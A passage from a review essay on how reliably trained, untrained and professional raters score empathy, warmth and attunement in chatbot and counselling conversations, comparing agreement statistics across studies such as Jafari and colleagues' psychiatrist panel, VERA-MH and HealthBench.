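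The average gain was 0.25, or 0.20 without curiosity. Almost everything else differed between the two projects. The new raters had passed an interview in which they explained their reasoning aloud, and they earned an hourly wage with a bonus. They also read different comments, which the researchers had selected with a model to include more examples of each quality. That selection could raise alpha by itself. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues saw agreement on compassion fall in weeks when the comments were unusually hostile and hardly any showed compassion.

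Their pilot studies suggest that better definitions also contributed. Each of the two pilots used 40 untrained crowd workers. Alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities in the first pilot and from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second, after the researchers refined the definitions. Even with training, meetings and better definitions, the raters' alpha for empathy was only 0.44, well below the 0.67 that the CLEO study required for moderate agreement.

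In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two raters with expertise in both psychology and language technology read online conversations in which one person sought emotional support. They classified that person's remarks by the psychological defence they showed, such as denial or humour. After each practice round of ten conversations, the team discussed disagreements and updated its written rules. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50 in the first round, then 0.43, 0.64 and 0.67.

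The raters apparently saw new conversations in each round, so they couldn't have improved by remembering the answers. But practice, discussion and changes to the rules all happened together, so it's unclear which of them helped. The dip in the second round came just after the team introduced a simpler procedure. The raters may still have been learning it, or those ten conversations may have been harder. In the main project, the raters reached a kappa of 0.64 across 200 conversations. By then, both raters could see suggestions from an AI system, which may have made their answers more alike.

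A better experiment would randomly assign raters to a manual alone or a manual with practice and feedback, then have both groups score the same unfamiliar material. None of these three projects did that. Their results make it likely that training helps, especially when considered with the reviews of frame-of-reference training, but the size of the gains is a poor guide to how much training alone would improve ratings of warmth.

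### Hours of training and levels of agreement

If practice mattered most, the raters who practised longest should agree most closely. An untrained pair is a useful comparison. In *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction*, Voutilainen, Henttonen and colleagues (2018) asked two university students to watch short extracts from therapy and rate the therapist's empathy from 1 to 9, based on their first impressions.

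| Study | What raters scored | Practice beforehand | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtrop and colleagues | Content of parenting sessions | 15 weeks, then weekly videos up to a pass mark of 0.70 | ICC 0.71 to 0.89 on seven scales, 0.38 on the eighth |
| Heinisch and colleagues | Mothers' sensitivity to infants | Weekly for six months, pass mark 0.85 | Weighted kappa 0.59 to 0.85, average 0.73 |
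| Niglio de Figueiredo and colleagues | Cancer doctors' communication | 24 to 32 hours | ICC 0.35 to 0.88, depending on the item |
| Frey-Vogel and colleagues | Residents' teaching | 3 hours | ICC 0.64 |
| Lee and colleagues | Therapists' empathy | Eight recorded sessions | ICC 0.90 for the mean of two raters |
| Xiao and colleagues | Counsellors' empathy | Training and supervision, hours not given | ICC 0.60 |
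| Voutilainen and colleagues | Therapists' empathy | None | ICC 0.58 for the mean of two raters |

The table gives no reason to expect a particular level of agreement from a particular number of hours of practice. The two psychologists who rated cancer doctors practised for at least 24 hours, yet their ICC on the typical item was 0.46. Lee and colleagues' raters practised on only eight recordings and have the highest figure in the table. Most projects in the table did, however, involve far more practice than the 90-minute calibration of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study.

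The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Lee and colleagues report the reliability of a nine-item total averaged across two raters, using a formula that ignores differences in how lenient the raters are. Each of those choices tends to raise the result. Holtrop and colleagues used a stricter statistic, ICC(1,1), which estimates the reliability of a single rater's score and counts differences in leniency as error.

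The figures from Lee and colleagues and from the untrained students are easier to compare, because both describe the average of two raters, exclude differences in raters' leniency and concern therapists' empathy. By the Spearman–Brown formula, Lee and colleagues' 0.90 for two raters implies about 0.82 for one, and the students' 0.58 implies about 0.41. Practice may account for some of that large difference. However, Lee and colleagues' raters watched whole sessions by trainees, whose empathy varied a good deal, while the students saw brief extracts from five experienced psychodynamic therapists, who show little emotion. Trained raters might have struggled with those extracts too.

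In the same study, two researchers with five to ten years' experience of analysing conversation judged whether each of those therapists' remarks challenged the client. Although they had practised on separate sessions and discussed their disagreements, their average kappa was only 0.47, with a range of 0.23 to 0.84. Voutilainen and colleagues attributed this to the subtlety of the challenges, many of which lay on the border between repeating a client's words and changing their meaning.

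Comparing questions within one study is more informative, because the raters and their training stay the same. The pair who rated cancer doctors reached an ICC of 0.88 on whether the doctor gave the patient a chance to ask questions. They reached 0.59 on recognising and naming the patient's emotions, 0.43 on offering emotional support, and 0.38 on adjusting the pace of the conversation and pausing appropriately. So after the same training, the raters agreed well on one behaviour and poorly on others that are closer to warmth and attunement.

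The psychologists agreed least, at 0.35, on how well the doctor had communicated overall. Niglio de Figueiredo and colleagues replaced that item with the average of all the items, which had an ICC of 0.66. Anyone who needs a single score for empathic communication could do the same. Random errors can cancel out when specific items are averaged, whereas raters giving an overall impression must each decide what matters most.

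The lowest ICC in the parenting study, 0.38, may reflect how Holtrop and colleagues divided up their rating scheme more than people's ability to recognise warmth. It belongs to the positive involvement scale, which concerns love and affection between parent and child. Raters judged how much the group leader taught about affection, not how affectionate anyone was. The programme also spreads this material across all its other topics. When Holtrop and colleagues grouped each item about affection with the topic it belonged to, such as giving clear directions, it fitted well with the other items there.

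Heinisch and colleagues studied sensitivity, which is closer to attunement. They define it as noticing a child's signals, interpreting them correctly, and responding promptly and appropriately. Their raters agreed well on intrusiveness (0.85) and the mother's positive feeling (0.80), fairly well on whether her response suited the child's needs (0.73), and less well on whether she responded at all (0.66). They agreed least on promptness (0.59), even though the manual defines it as a response within three seconds.

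That result suggests that observable behaviour is not always easy to rate. Timing a response is simple once raters agree on what the infant's signal was, but one rater may see a signal in a slight turn of the head where another sees nothing. Similarly, raters of chatbot conversations must notice that Mara's mood has changed before they can judge whether a reply follows the change, so practice in rating attunement should include practice in identifying the user's cues.

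Xiao and colleagues' raters reached an ICC of 0.60 on a seven-point empathy scale. When the researchers reduced the scores to high or low, kappa was 0.74, but this distinction was fairly easy because the two groups of sessions averaged 5.9 and 2.2 points. Trained raters may be reliable enough to pick out a cold counsellor but unable to rank several kind ones, which is a problem for comparing well-tuned chatbots because that task is closer to ranking kind counsellors.

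### An hour of training for crowd raters

Kumar and colleagues state that neither training crowd workers nor averaging their scores closes the gap with experts. If they are right, there is little reason to pay for training. But their evidence on training comes from just one of their four sets of conversations, the Reddit posts about mental health, which eight trained crowd raters had labelled several years earlier.

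For *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), the researchers hired the raters through Upwork, a freelancer marketplace, because they expected ordinary short-term crowd work to give poor results on empathy. Each rater had 30 to 60 minutes of phone calls in total and got feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Raters then judged whether each reply showed no, weak or strong signs of three qualities, and highlighted the words that led to their decision. Agreement between pairs of raters averaged a kappa of 0.69, which the researchers note is higher than the roughly 0.60 that earlier studies found for empathy in face-to-face therapy.

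The trained crowd raters agreed quite well with one another. Kumar and colleagues also compared their ratings with those of three communication experts, and point to the question about exploring the other person's experiences, on which the crowd raters clearly fell short. But the full table in the preprint is more favourable to training. The other sets of conversations included similar questions, which crowd raters with no reported training had answered. The figures in the table below are weighted kappas.

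| Quality | Experts with each other | Experts with trained crowd | Similar question: experts with each other | Similar question: experts with untrained crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Showing understanding | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The trained raters were closer to the experts on all three qualities, and much closer on warmth. Their agreement with the experts on warmth passed 0.58, the experts' median across all questions, which no other crowd group did on any question. (The preprint's text gives 0.63 as the crowd's highest figure, but its table has 0.70.) The trained raters' agreement with the experts averaged 0.53 across their three questions, compared with 0.27 for the untrained raters across the other 18.

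This comparison probably understates the trained raters' ability, because only one of them scored each Reddit conversation, while the untrained raters' scores were averaged wherever more than one person had rated a conversation. None of the sets averaged the scores of several trained crowd raters, so Kumar and colleagues' data can't show how closely such an average would match the experts' scores.

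The trained raters' advantage may still have other causes. They scored different conversations on a shorter scale, and the researchers had hired them individually for a longer job. Crowd raters were not randomly assigned to training. On the question about exploring experiences, the gap between experts and crowd was 0.25 with training and 0.26 without it. The trained raters' higher score may therefore simply reflect an easier question, which partly supports Kumar and colleagues.

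Some of the remaining disagreement may even show that the training worked. In the conversation with the lonely Reddit user, the experts thought the crowd rater was wrong to treat "I reconnected with an old friend" as a sign of understanding. Yet under the scheme the crowd raters had learned, a reply can communicate understanding strongly by describing a similar experience. Its example is telling someone on the verge of an anxiety attack that you have them too. The rater may have been applying the scheme correctly, while the experts, who had received only a brief overview of it, relied on their own idea of understanding.

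The trained raters also rarely used the middle of the scale for this quality. Across 3,081 Reddit replies, they rated communication of understanding as strong in 1,321 and weak in only 115. An expert who rates a paraphrase as weak will therefore often disagree with them, even when both have noticed the same words. Feedback from those experts might have corrected this habit, but the raters were trained years before the experts scored anything.

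Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the comparison as one with "everyday people", which hides the contrast between the trained crowd raters and the rest. The raters who scored the chats about work had seen written examples for each behaviour, but these alone don't seem to have been enough. Kumar and colleagues also cite research on person-centred messages in which trained raters reached an alpha of 0.73 on 15-minute conversations, roughly the level that experts reach on short written messages. These results suggest that brief training helps lay raters judge some qualities, but that an hour is not enough for all of them.

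### Drift after training

Raters can change how they use a scale after training ends. They may become stricter as they see more examples, forget a rule, or invent a shortcut for a case that keeps coming up. Xiao and colleagues treat this drift as a well-known problem with human rating and one reason to automate it, though they don't measure it in their own raters.

Heinisch and colleagues' students had to pass 0.85 before scoring the study's videos, but a later check on 17 recordings gave an average of 0.73. The drop could be drift, but a simpler explanation is that trainees who keep taking tests until they pass will sometimes pass by luck, and their next result will tend to be lower even if they haven't changed. The later recordings may also have been harder to score. The researchers could have separated these explanations by slipping some of the original test videos in among the new ones.

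Repeated double scoring detects drift only when raters start to disagree. If a whole team slowly becomes more generous, its members will still agree with each other. Regular meetings make this more likely, because a rater who persuades colleagues to accept a new interpretation changes everyone's scores. A more useful check is to have raters rescore some early recordings without telling them they are repeats, and compare the new scores with the originals.

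Some changes after training are improvements. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' raters were still finding problems with the definitions weeks after they started work. One advised, "Don't finalize the attribute categories and definitions till after the training week." But if a team decides in the sixth week that sarcasm can't count as compassion, its scores from the first five weeks follow a different rule. The team has to correct the affected scores or accept that early and late scores aren't comparable.

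Drift does the most harm when raters score conversations in the order they took place. Suppose a team rates one version of a chatbot in March and the next in June. If the raters have become more generous, the new version will appear warmer. Mixing conversations from both versions and hiding which is which prevents this. Niglio de Figueiredo and colleagues similarly did not tell their raters whether a consultation took place before or after the doctor was coached.

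Keeping raters close to a fixed standard also has a drawback when the aim is to learn how ordinary people react. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* argues that lay raters are better suited than clinicians to judging empathy because their reactions are closer to a patient's. Yet the two lay raters in that study had met three times to align their answers. Each meeting presumably made them more consistent and a little less like patients reading a doctor's message for the first time.

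## How far clinicians and other professionals agree

Developers who want professional judgement of a chatbot often hire clinicians, brief them for an hour or two and average their scores. Such panels tend to agree only modestly about qualities like empathy. Jafari and colleagues argue that their own panel disagreed because its members held different but equally defensible views of good care, which better calibration could not have reconciled. If that is true of clinicians in general, long rater training would do little to increase their agreement, and their average score would be a compromise that matches none of their views.

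### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Four language models each answered 90 invented messages from people with mental health problems. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the problem. One about drinking begins, "My after-work routine has gotten a bit more... elaborate these days." Three psychiatrists, with four to 13 years of clinical experience, scored all 360 replies on eight factors without knowing which model had written them. They first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences.

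Every factor had a five-point scale with 5 as the best score. The last three columns give each psychiatrist's average.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Krippendorff's alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
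| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

All eight ICCs are poor by Cicchetti's thresholds, and even the average of the three psychiatrists' scores has a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the factor. The psychiatrists agreed most on active listening, which the scale describes partly as paraphrasing and asking clarifying questions. They agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the model's limits and advises professional help when the user needs it.

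Psychiatrist A was generally the most lenient, giving higher scores than C in 52% of comparisons and lower scores in 15%. Their averages differed by 1.69 points on boundaries and 1.24 on empathy, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

### Three clinical outlooks

Each psychiatrist then gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes, and Jafari and colleagues identify a different outlook in each. Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked of every reply, "could this hurt someone?" Replies that avoided harm generally passed, even if they offered little else. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would stay engaged and seek help, so a safe but cold reply could still fail because it might drive the person away.

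Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context. A chatbot has very little information about who is reading, so C wanted it to state its limits explicitly. C gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A gave high marks as long as a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists understood the task and disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. More discussion could have brought their scores together only by persuading someone to give up a reasonable philosophy, and the scores would then have measured conformity to the group. Psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and Jafari and colleagues also think there was no correct answer for discussion to uncover.

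The argument is that each psychiatrist applied a stable standard in their ratings and that no calibration could reconcile those standards. The interviews are better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### What leniency explains

Differences in leniency alone can push alpha below zero, as they did in the earlier example of two raters who put six replies in exactly the same order. They could also explain the negative alpha on boundaries, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. With three raters who score everything, interval alpha turns negative once the variance from leniency is more than three times the real variance between replies. For boundaries, the published averages and score distributions suggest that it was six to eight times the real variance.

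Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 for boundaries. The paper stresses that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4. However, C also gave a 2 in 89% of the cases where A gave some other score, so C's score hardly depended on A's. C applied a strict standard that almost no reply met, rather than consistently disliking what A liked.

A consistency ICC, which ignores differences in leniency, would measure how far the psychiatrists agreed on the order of the replies. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) report both consistency and absolute agreement when comparing LLM judges with clinicians in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, but Jafari and colleagues report only absolute agreement. Jafari and colleagues' other figures imply a consistency ICC of around 0.2 to 0.3 for boundaries. For empathy, it would be about 0.3 to 0.4 if each psychiatrist's scores had a standard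 deviation between 0.6 and 0.9 points. Differences in leniency therefore account for much of the disagreement, but the psychiatrists would still have agreed poorly on which replies were more empathic.

Range restriction probably lowered some of the figures too. The three psychiatrists' scores were typically 0.47 points from their average on likelihood of harm, compared with 0.60 on empathy. Yet the ICC was lower for likelihood of harm, where most replies scored near the top and there was less real variation between them.

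The psychiatrists may also have meant different things by an empathy score. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, so B may have based both on one overall impression. The correlation was 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. C's boundaries scores barely varied, so they couldn't have correlated strongly with much, but Jafari and colleagues treat C's low correlation as evidence of yet another way of thinking.

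### The harm scores point the other way

On the harm scales in Jafari and colleagues' appendix, higher scores mean less harm. A 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. Psychiatrist C, with averages of 4.73 and 4.78, therefore saw the least harm of the three raters. In the paper itself, Jafari and colleagues interpret higher scores as more potential harm, so they conclude that C saw the replies as both more dangerous and less adequate than the others did. They call this a unified clinical framework.

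C is unlikely to have misread the scale. The full descriptions appeared beside every reply, and if C had read the scale in reverse, C's ratings would mean that nearly all the replies were likely to kill someone.

The correction weakens the match between the interviews and the ratings. C told the interviewers that the harm in a reply was often a missed opportunity to direct someone to appropriate help. That view should have led C to give lower scores, at least to the replies that C found inadequate. Psychiatrist B saw the most harm, although the paper attributes the safety-first outlook to A. The three outlooks don't predict these patterns, though the patterns may have good explanations.

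The interviews explain the boundaries scores much better. C described a strict rule and scored in line with it. But the researchers held the interviews after the ratings, specifically to explain the statistical patterns, and that makes it easy to find a philosophy behind any set of scores. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so nobody can tell whether another engagement-centred psychiatrist would have scored like B. A stronger test would be to have a larger group describe their outlooks before rating, then check whether the descriptions predicted the ratings.

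### Whether more calibration would have helped

It looks like clearer wording could have settled the dispute over disclaimers. On the boundaries scale, a 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 requires the reply to state the model's role clearly and recommend professional care where appropriate. There is no obvious score for a reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep and sensibly suggests seeing a doctor. C focused on the missing disclaimer, and A on the suggestion. C's reading is arguably closer to the written scale, so A may have been departing from the instructions as well as expressing a philosophy.

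The empathy scale has a similar problem because it combines warmth with the absence of judgement and stigma. The reply that sides with Mara contains more than one validating statement, which suggests a 4, but it is also harsh about her sister. A psychiatrist who took "non-judgemental" to apply only to Mara could reasonably score it higher than one who applied it to everyone. If the raters practised on examples like this, the difference would show, and the team could decide which reading it wanted.

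Ninety minutes was a short time to find and settle such questions on eight scales, and the paper mentions no standard of agreement that the psychiatrists had to reach before starting. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) report in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* that coders in earlier studies of a scheme for rating motivational interviewing, a counselling method, had 39 to 40 hours of training. Longer training doesn't guarantee agreement, since the psychologists who practised for at least 24 hours before rating cancer doctors still agreed poorly on several emotional qualities. But Jafari and colleagues didn't try longer training. They even allow in their limitations section that differences in framework might remain and "could be addressed with further calibration refinement", which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

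Nobody rated the same reply twice, either, so the study can't separate a lasting difference of view from a momentary one. A psychiatrist with a coherent standard should give much the same score a month later, but people often change their judgements. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), the source of the language-inference labels that Chew and colleagues reanalysed, raters who later reviewed their own labels identified errors in 188 of 500 items. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline category. C would probably have repeated the 2s for boundaries, but it is much less certain that any of the three would have repeated their empathy scores.

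### Six clinicians who mostly agreed

The best evidence that professionals' disagreement can be reduced comes from a panel that judged conversations about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a rating scheme developed at the mental health company Spring Health. Language models played users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with chatbots. Six licensed clinicians (two psychologists and four counsellors or therapists) were trained and calibrated on the scheme. Three of them then rated each conversation independently.

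The clinicians answered 30 specific items, each with a definition. Rules converted their answers into ratings on five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation, and respecting the limits of AI. For example, a chatbot that never asked a clear question about safety when it needed to was rated as having high potential for harm on confirming risk. A chatbot that failed to disclose or remind users that it was an AI counted as suboptimal, which settled the question that had divided A and C.

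All three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases, and any two of them agreed about 83% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). The researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 for the first set and 0.77 for all three sets together, so there was little sign of drift.

Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, report that their psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In their data, however, the average deviation was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602 points) than for those about suicidal ideation (0.598) or self-harm (0.566). It was lowest for replies to people with ADHD (0.461). The 0.14-point difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest, and the high agreement in the VERA-MH study strongly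 suggests that clinicians can judge replies about suicide consistently.

The two panels had different tasks, however. Many VERA-MH items concern actions that are easy to identify, such as giving the number of a crisis line, and raters choose between broad categories instead of five levels of empathy. The overall alpha also combines all five dimensions, and agreement varied between them, so it doesn't estimate how well clinicians agree about support or warmth. All six VERA-MH raters worked for the company behind the scheme, so they may have had more similar outlooks to begin with than three psychiatrists from different backgrounds.

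Even among these clinicians, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 27.5% of the 229 disagreements between pairs. The scheme makes this more likely because one serious fault determines the rating for the whole dimension. If one clinician thinks a question about safety was clear enough and another doesn't, that alone can put their ratings at opposite extremes. Bentley and colleagues treat this as a reason to clarify the definitions, especially for guiding users to human care, where ratings were split 34% of the time.

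Part of Jafari and colleagues' argument still holds. The people who wrote the VERA-MH scheme had already decided that a chatbot should remind users it is an AI, so the clinicians only had to check whether it had done so, even if they disagreed with the rule. Clear rules can therefore make ratings consistent without changing the raters' opinions. Kumar and colleagues likewise describe some of their experts' disagreements as reasonable and warn that expert ratings "should not be treated as ground truth".

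The psychiatrists probably disagreed because of a mixture of leniency, gaps in the scales, noise and real differences of principle. Jafari and colleagues make a good case that differences of principle contributed to the disagreement about boundaries. They have little evidence that these were the main cause of the disagreement about empathy, or that longer training would have failed.

### Percentages from OpenAI's clinicians

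OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a larger exercise in less detail. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about psychosis and other severe symptoms, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on AI. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

How good that is depends on how often the clinicians called a reply undesirable, which the company doesn't report. The following figures assume that two clinicians used the label equally often.

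| Replies each clinician calls undesirable | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if they agree on 71% | Kappa if they agree on 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so undesirable replies were presumably not rare and the upper rows are more plausible. If so, the clinicians agreed moderately, but less well than the VERA-MH panel. Their agreement is harder to compare with that of the three psychiatrists, because deciding whether a reply is acceptable is simpler than scoring its empathy from 1 to 5, and a kappa for two categories isn't directly comparable with an ICC.

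### Counsellors without calibration

Kiuchi and colleagues chose not to calibrate their raters, because they thought training a dedicated team for every study would be hard to sustain and they wanted the separate judgements of several professionals. Fifteen counselling experts, 11 of them with at least ten years' experience, rated 18 complete sessions in Japanese in which one language model played the counsellor and another the client. Each session got eight to ten ratings on five scales, four of them adapted from the motivational interviewing scheme.

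A single expert counsellor's ratings had a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26 on empathy, partnership, encouraging the client to talk about change, and overall quality. The psychiatrists' reliability on empathy was about the same, at 0.204, although they had 90 minutes of calibration and the counsellors had none. Short calibration gave no obvious advantage, but the conversations and scales differed too much for the comparison to show that it was useless.

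The ICC was only 0.03 for "softening sustain talk", which means responding well when clients argue against changing. The experts found the simulated clients compliant, with little resistance or ambivalence, so there was hardly any sustain talk to soften. The low ICC is therefore very weak evidence about the experts' skill.

The study also reports reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings on the other four scales. By the Spearman–Brown formula, those figures correspond to 15 raters per session, but nine people typically rated a session. The reliability with nine raters would be about 0.69 to 0.76, which is still much higher than one expert's.

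Those averages were good enough to detect a large difference. The same counselling model scored higher with a structured prompt, which told it to reflect the client's words twice before each question, than with a minimal one. Its empathy score rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale. A panel of experts who agree poorly with one another can therefore compare two versions of a chatbot, if the versions differ enough and the same experts rate both.

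### Professionals who share a scheme

Professionals don't always agree closely, even on simpler tasks. In *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that imitate patients with depression, 20 mental health professionals worked in groups of five. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two raters) was 0.57 on whether a message was emotionally positive or negative. It was 0.43 when they compared pairs of conversation snippets, even though the researchers had chosen pairs from models that their automated test ranked well apart.

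People who have built a rating scheme together may agree more closely. In *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (2024), three experienced developers of a guideline rated 79 counselling sessions. They reached an ICC of 0.76 on whether counsellor and client shared goals, 0.66 on their approach to the work, and 0.65 on the emotional bond between them. The bond is close to warmth, and the developers agreed on it far more closely than the psychiatrists did on empathy. Developing a guideline gives people plenty of practice and discussion, but it also selects people who already think alike, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

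### Physicians judging medical replies

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical replies, offers much more data on professional disagreement, although little of it concerns warmth. Physicians decide whether a reply meets a written criterion, such as seeking missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had just two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37.

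Borgohain and Mariathas report that the original HealthBench researchers put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. That is lower than the raw rate in the data, presumably because the HealthBench researchers used a different measure.

Differences in leniency between raters accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in physicians' decisions, but more than half of the variance in psychiatrists' ratings on the boundaries scale. Written criteria with a yes/no answer reduce the effect of a rater's general leniency or strictness, though physicians can still disagree about particular replies.

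Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 15.8% of the variance to the criteria and 81.8% to disagreement over particular cases and momentary noise. The second figure is too high because their model has no term for the quality of the reply. When every physician recognises that one reply is better than another, the model counts that difference as disagreement or noise. The rate at which physicians disagreed implies that disagreement of all kinds, including noise, makes up about 60% of the total variance.

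Their most useful result is about why physicians disagreed. A separate group process had marked some conversations as lacking information or being ambiguously worded, and others as involving genuine medical uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or unclear, 13.4% of those with only genuine medical uncertainty, and 13.2% of those with neither. This suggests that professionals disagree partly because they fill in missing or unclear information in different ways. It doesn't refute Jafari and colleagues, because medical uncertainty is not the same as a difference in clinical philosophy.

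Psychiatrist B described this problem in the interviews: "I might imagine a different person than you do." One clinician might picture Mara as mildly hurt and another as isolated and depressed, so they would want different replies. Telling both more about her could bring their scores closer without asking either to change their idea of good care. But most of the disagreement would remain, because the information gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in whether the physicians disagreed.

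### Experience and accuracy

Years of practice don't seem to explain why some panels agreed and others didn't. The VERA-MH clinicians had eight to 21 years of experience, but most of the Japanese counsellors had at least ten and agreed far less. Psychiatrists can also disagree about patients they have met. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, in which agreement on major depression had a kappa of only 0.28.

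Clinicians who agree on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user may still be wrong about which response would keep that person safe. Jafari and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians' predictions of suicide were only slightly better than chance.

Clinical experience improves accuracy a little. A meta-analysis of studies from 1970 to 1996 found that the judgements of clinicians with more experience or education were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. An update covered 6,685 clinicians in studies from 1997 to 2010. It found a difference of 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.26. With a difference of 0.16, a more experienced clinician would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if experience made no difference.

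One reason may be that clinicians often don't find out whether a judgement was right. Psychiatrist A made a similar point about rating chatbots, saying that a reassuring reply can feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Raters in training get prompt feedback, but usually only on whether their scores match someone else's.

These reviews give a developer little reason to pay extra for a rater with 20 years of experience instead of five. For ratings of warmth, the money may be better spent on practice with the scale. The reviews compared clinicians with one another, so they don't imply that a lay person would judge as well as a psychiatrist.

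## Whether trained raters agree with the people addressed

Raters can agree closely about a conversation and still be wrong about how it felt to the person addressed. Their scores are then reliable, but not valid as a measure of that person's experience. The obvious way to test the validity of warmth and attunement ratings is to ask the person addressed. Few studies do this, and those that do have to allow for people giving polite answers.

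### Paraphrases that anyone can count

Raters who scored understanding by counting paraphrases would all give a high score to a reply that began, "So your sister forgot your birthday and now you feel stupid." But Mara, the person it was addressed to, might feel that nobody had listened.

Psychotherapists call remarks meant to convey an understanding of the client *empathic reflections*. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) point out that coders can identify these remarks reliably within a given coding system. Their paper, *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined studies of 43 groups of clients, 2,710 people in all, and found an average correlation of 0.02 between the presence or number of reflections and measures of effectiveness. The correlation was close to zero whether researchers looked at the client's next remark, the whole session or the results of treatment.

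The method may have lowered that average slightly, because Elliott and colleagues entered a correlation of zero where a paper reported only that a result was not significant. Therapists may also offer more reflections to clients who are struggling, which would make helpful reflections look useless when researchers compare whole treatments. That problem is smaller when researchers look at what the client says next, where the average was −0.01.

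A count of empathic reflections leaves out how clients received them. In one example from Elliott and colleagues, a therapist offered Paula, a client in emotion-focused therapy, a guess about what lay behind her feelings of failure. Paula fell silent, sighed, waited almost nine seconds and said "no". A coder would still count the remark as an empathic reflection, because the definition depends on what the therapist was trying to do. Elliott and colleagues found no quantitative research on how skilfully therapists delivered their reflections, so the studies could not separate remarks like this one from remarks that clients welcomed.

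### What the recipients reported

In one of the four collections that Kumar and colleagues used, people described a problem aloud and a stranger wrote back. The recipients of these replies rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The three communication experts and the crowd raters answered the same six questions on the recipients' behalf. The collection has three more questions, on emotional support, practical advice and effort, but no recipient ratings for them.

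The experts agreed with one another fairly well on the six questions, with median kappas between 0.55 and 0.65. But they agreed poorly with the recipients, with a median agreement of 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowd.

Kumar and colleagues doubt that the crowd raters really understood the recipients better. The recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it feels rude to criticise a stranger's attempt at kindness. If the crowd raters were generous for the same reason, the two groups' scores would look alike even if the crowd raters understood the recipients no better.

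The arithmetic of weighted kappa limits how much this can explain. With the quadratic weights that Kumar and colleagues used, the agreement between two sets of scores, A and B, is

kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²)

The covariance is positive only if A and B tend to give their higher scores to the same responses. If crowd raters were as generous as the recipients but couldn't tell which responses the recipients liked, the covariance and kappa would both be about zero, so shared generosity alone can't produce a kappa of 0.33.

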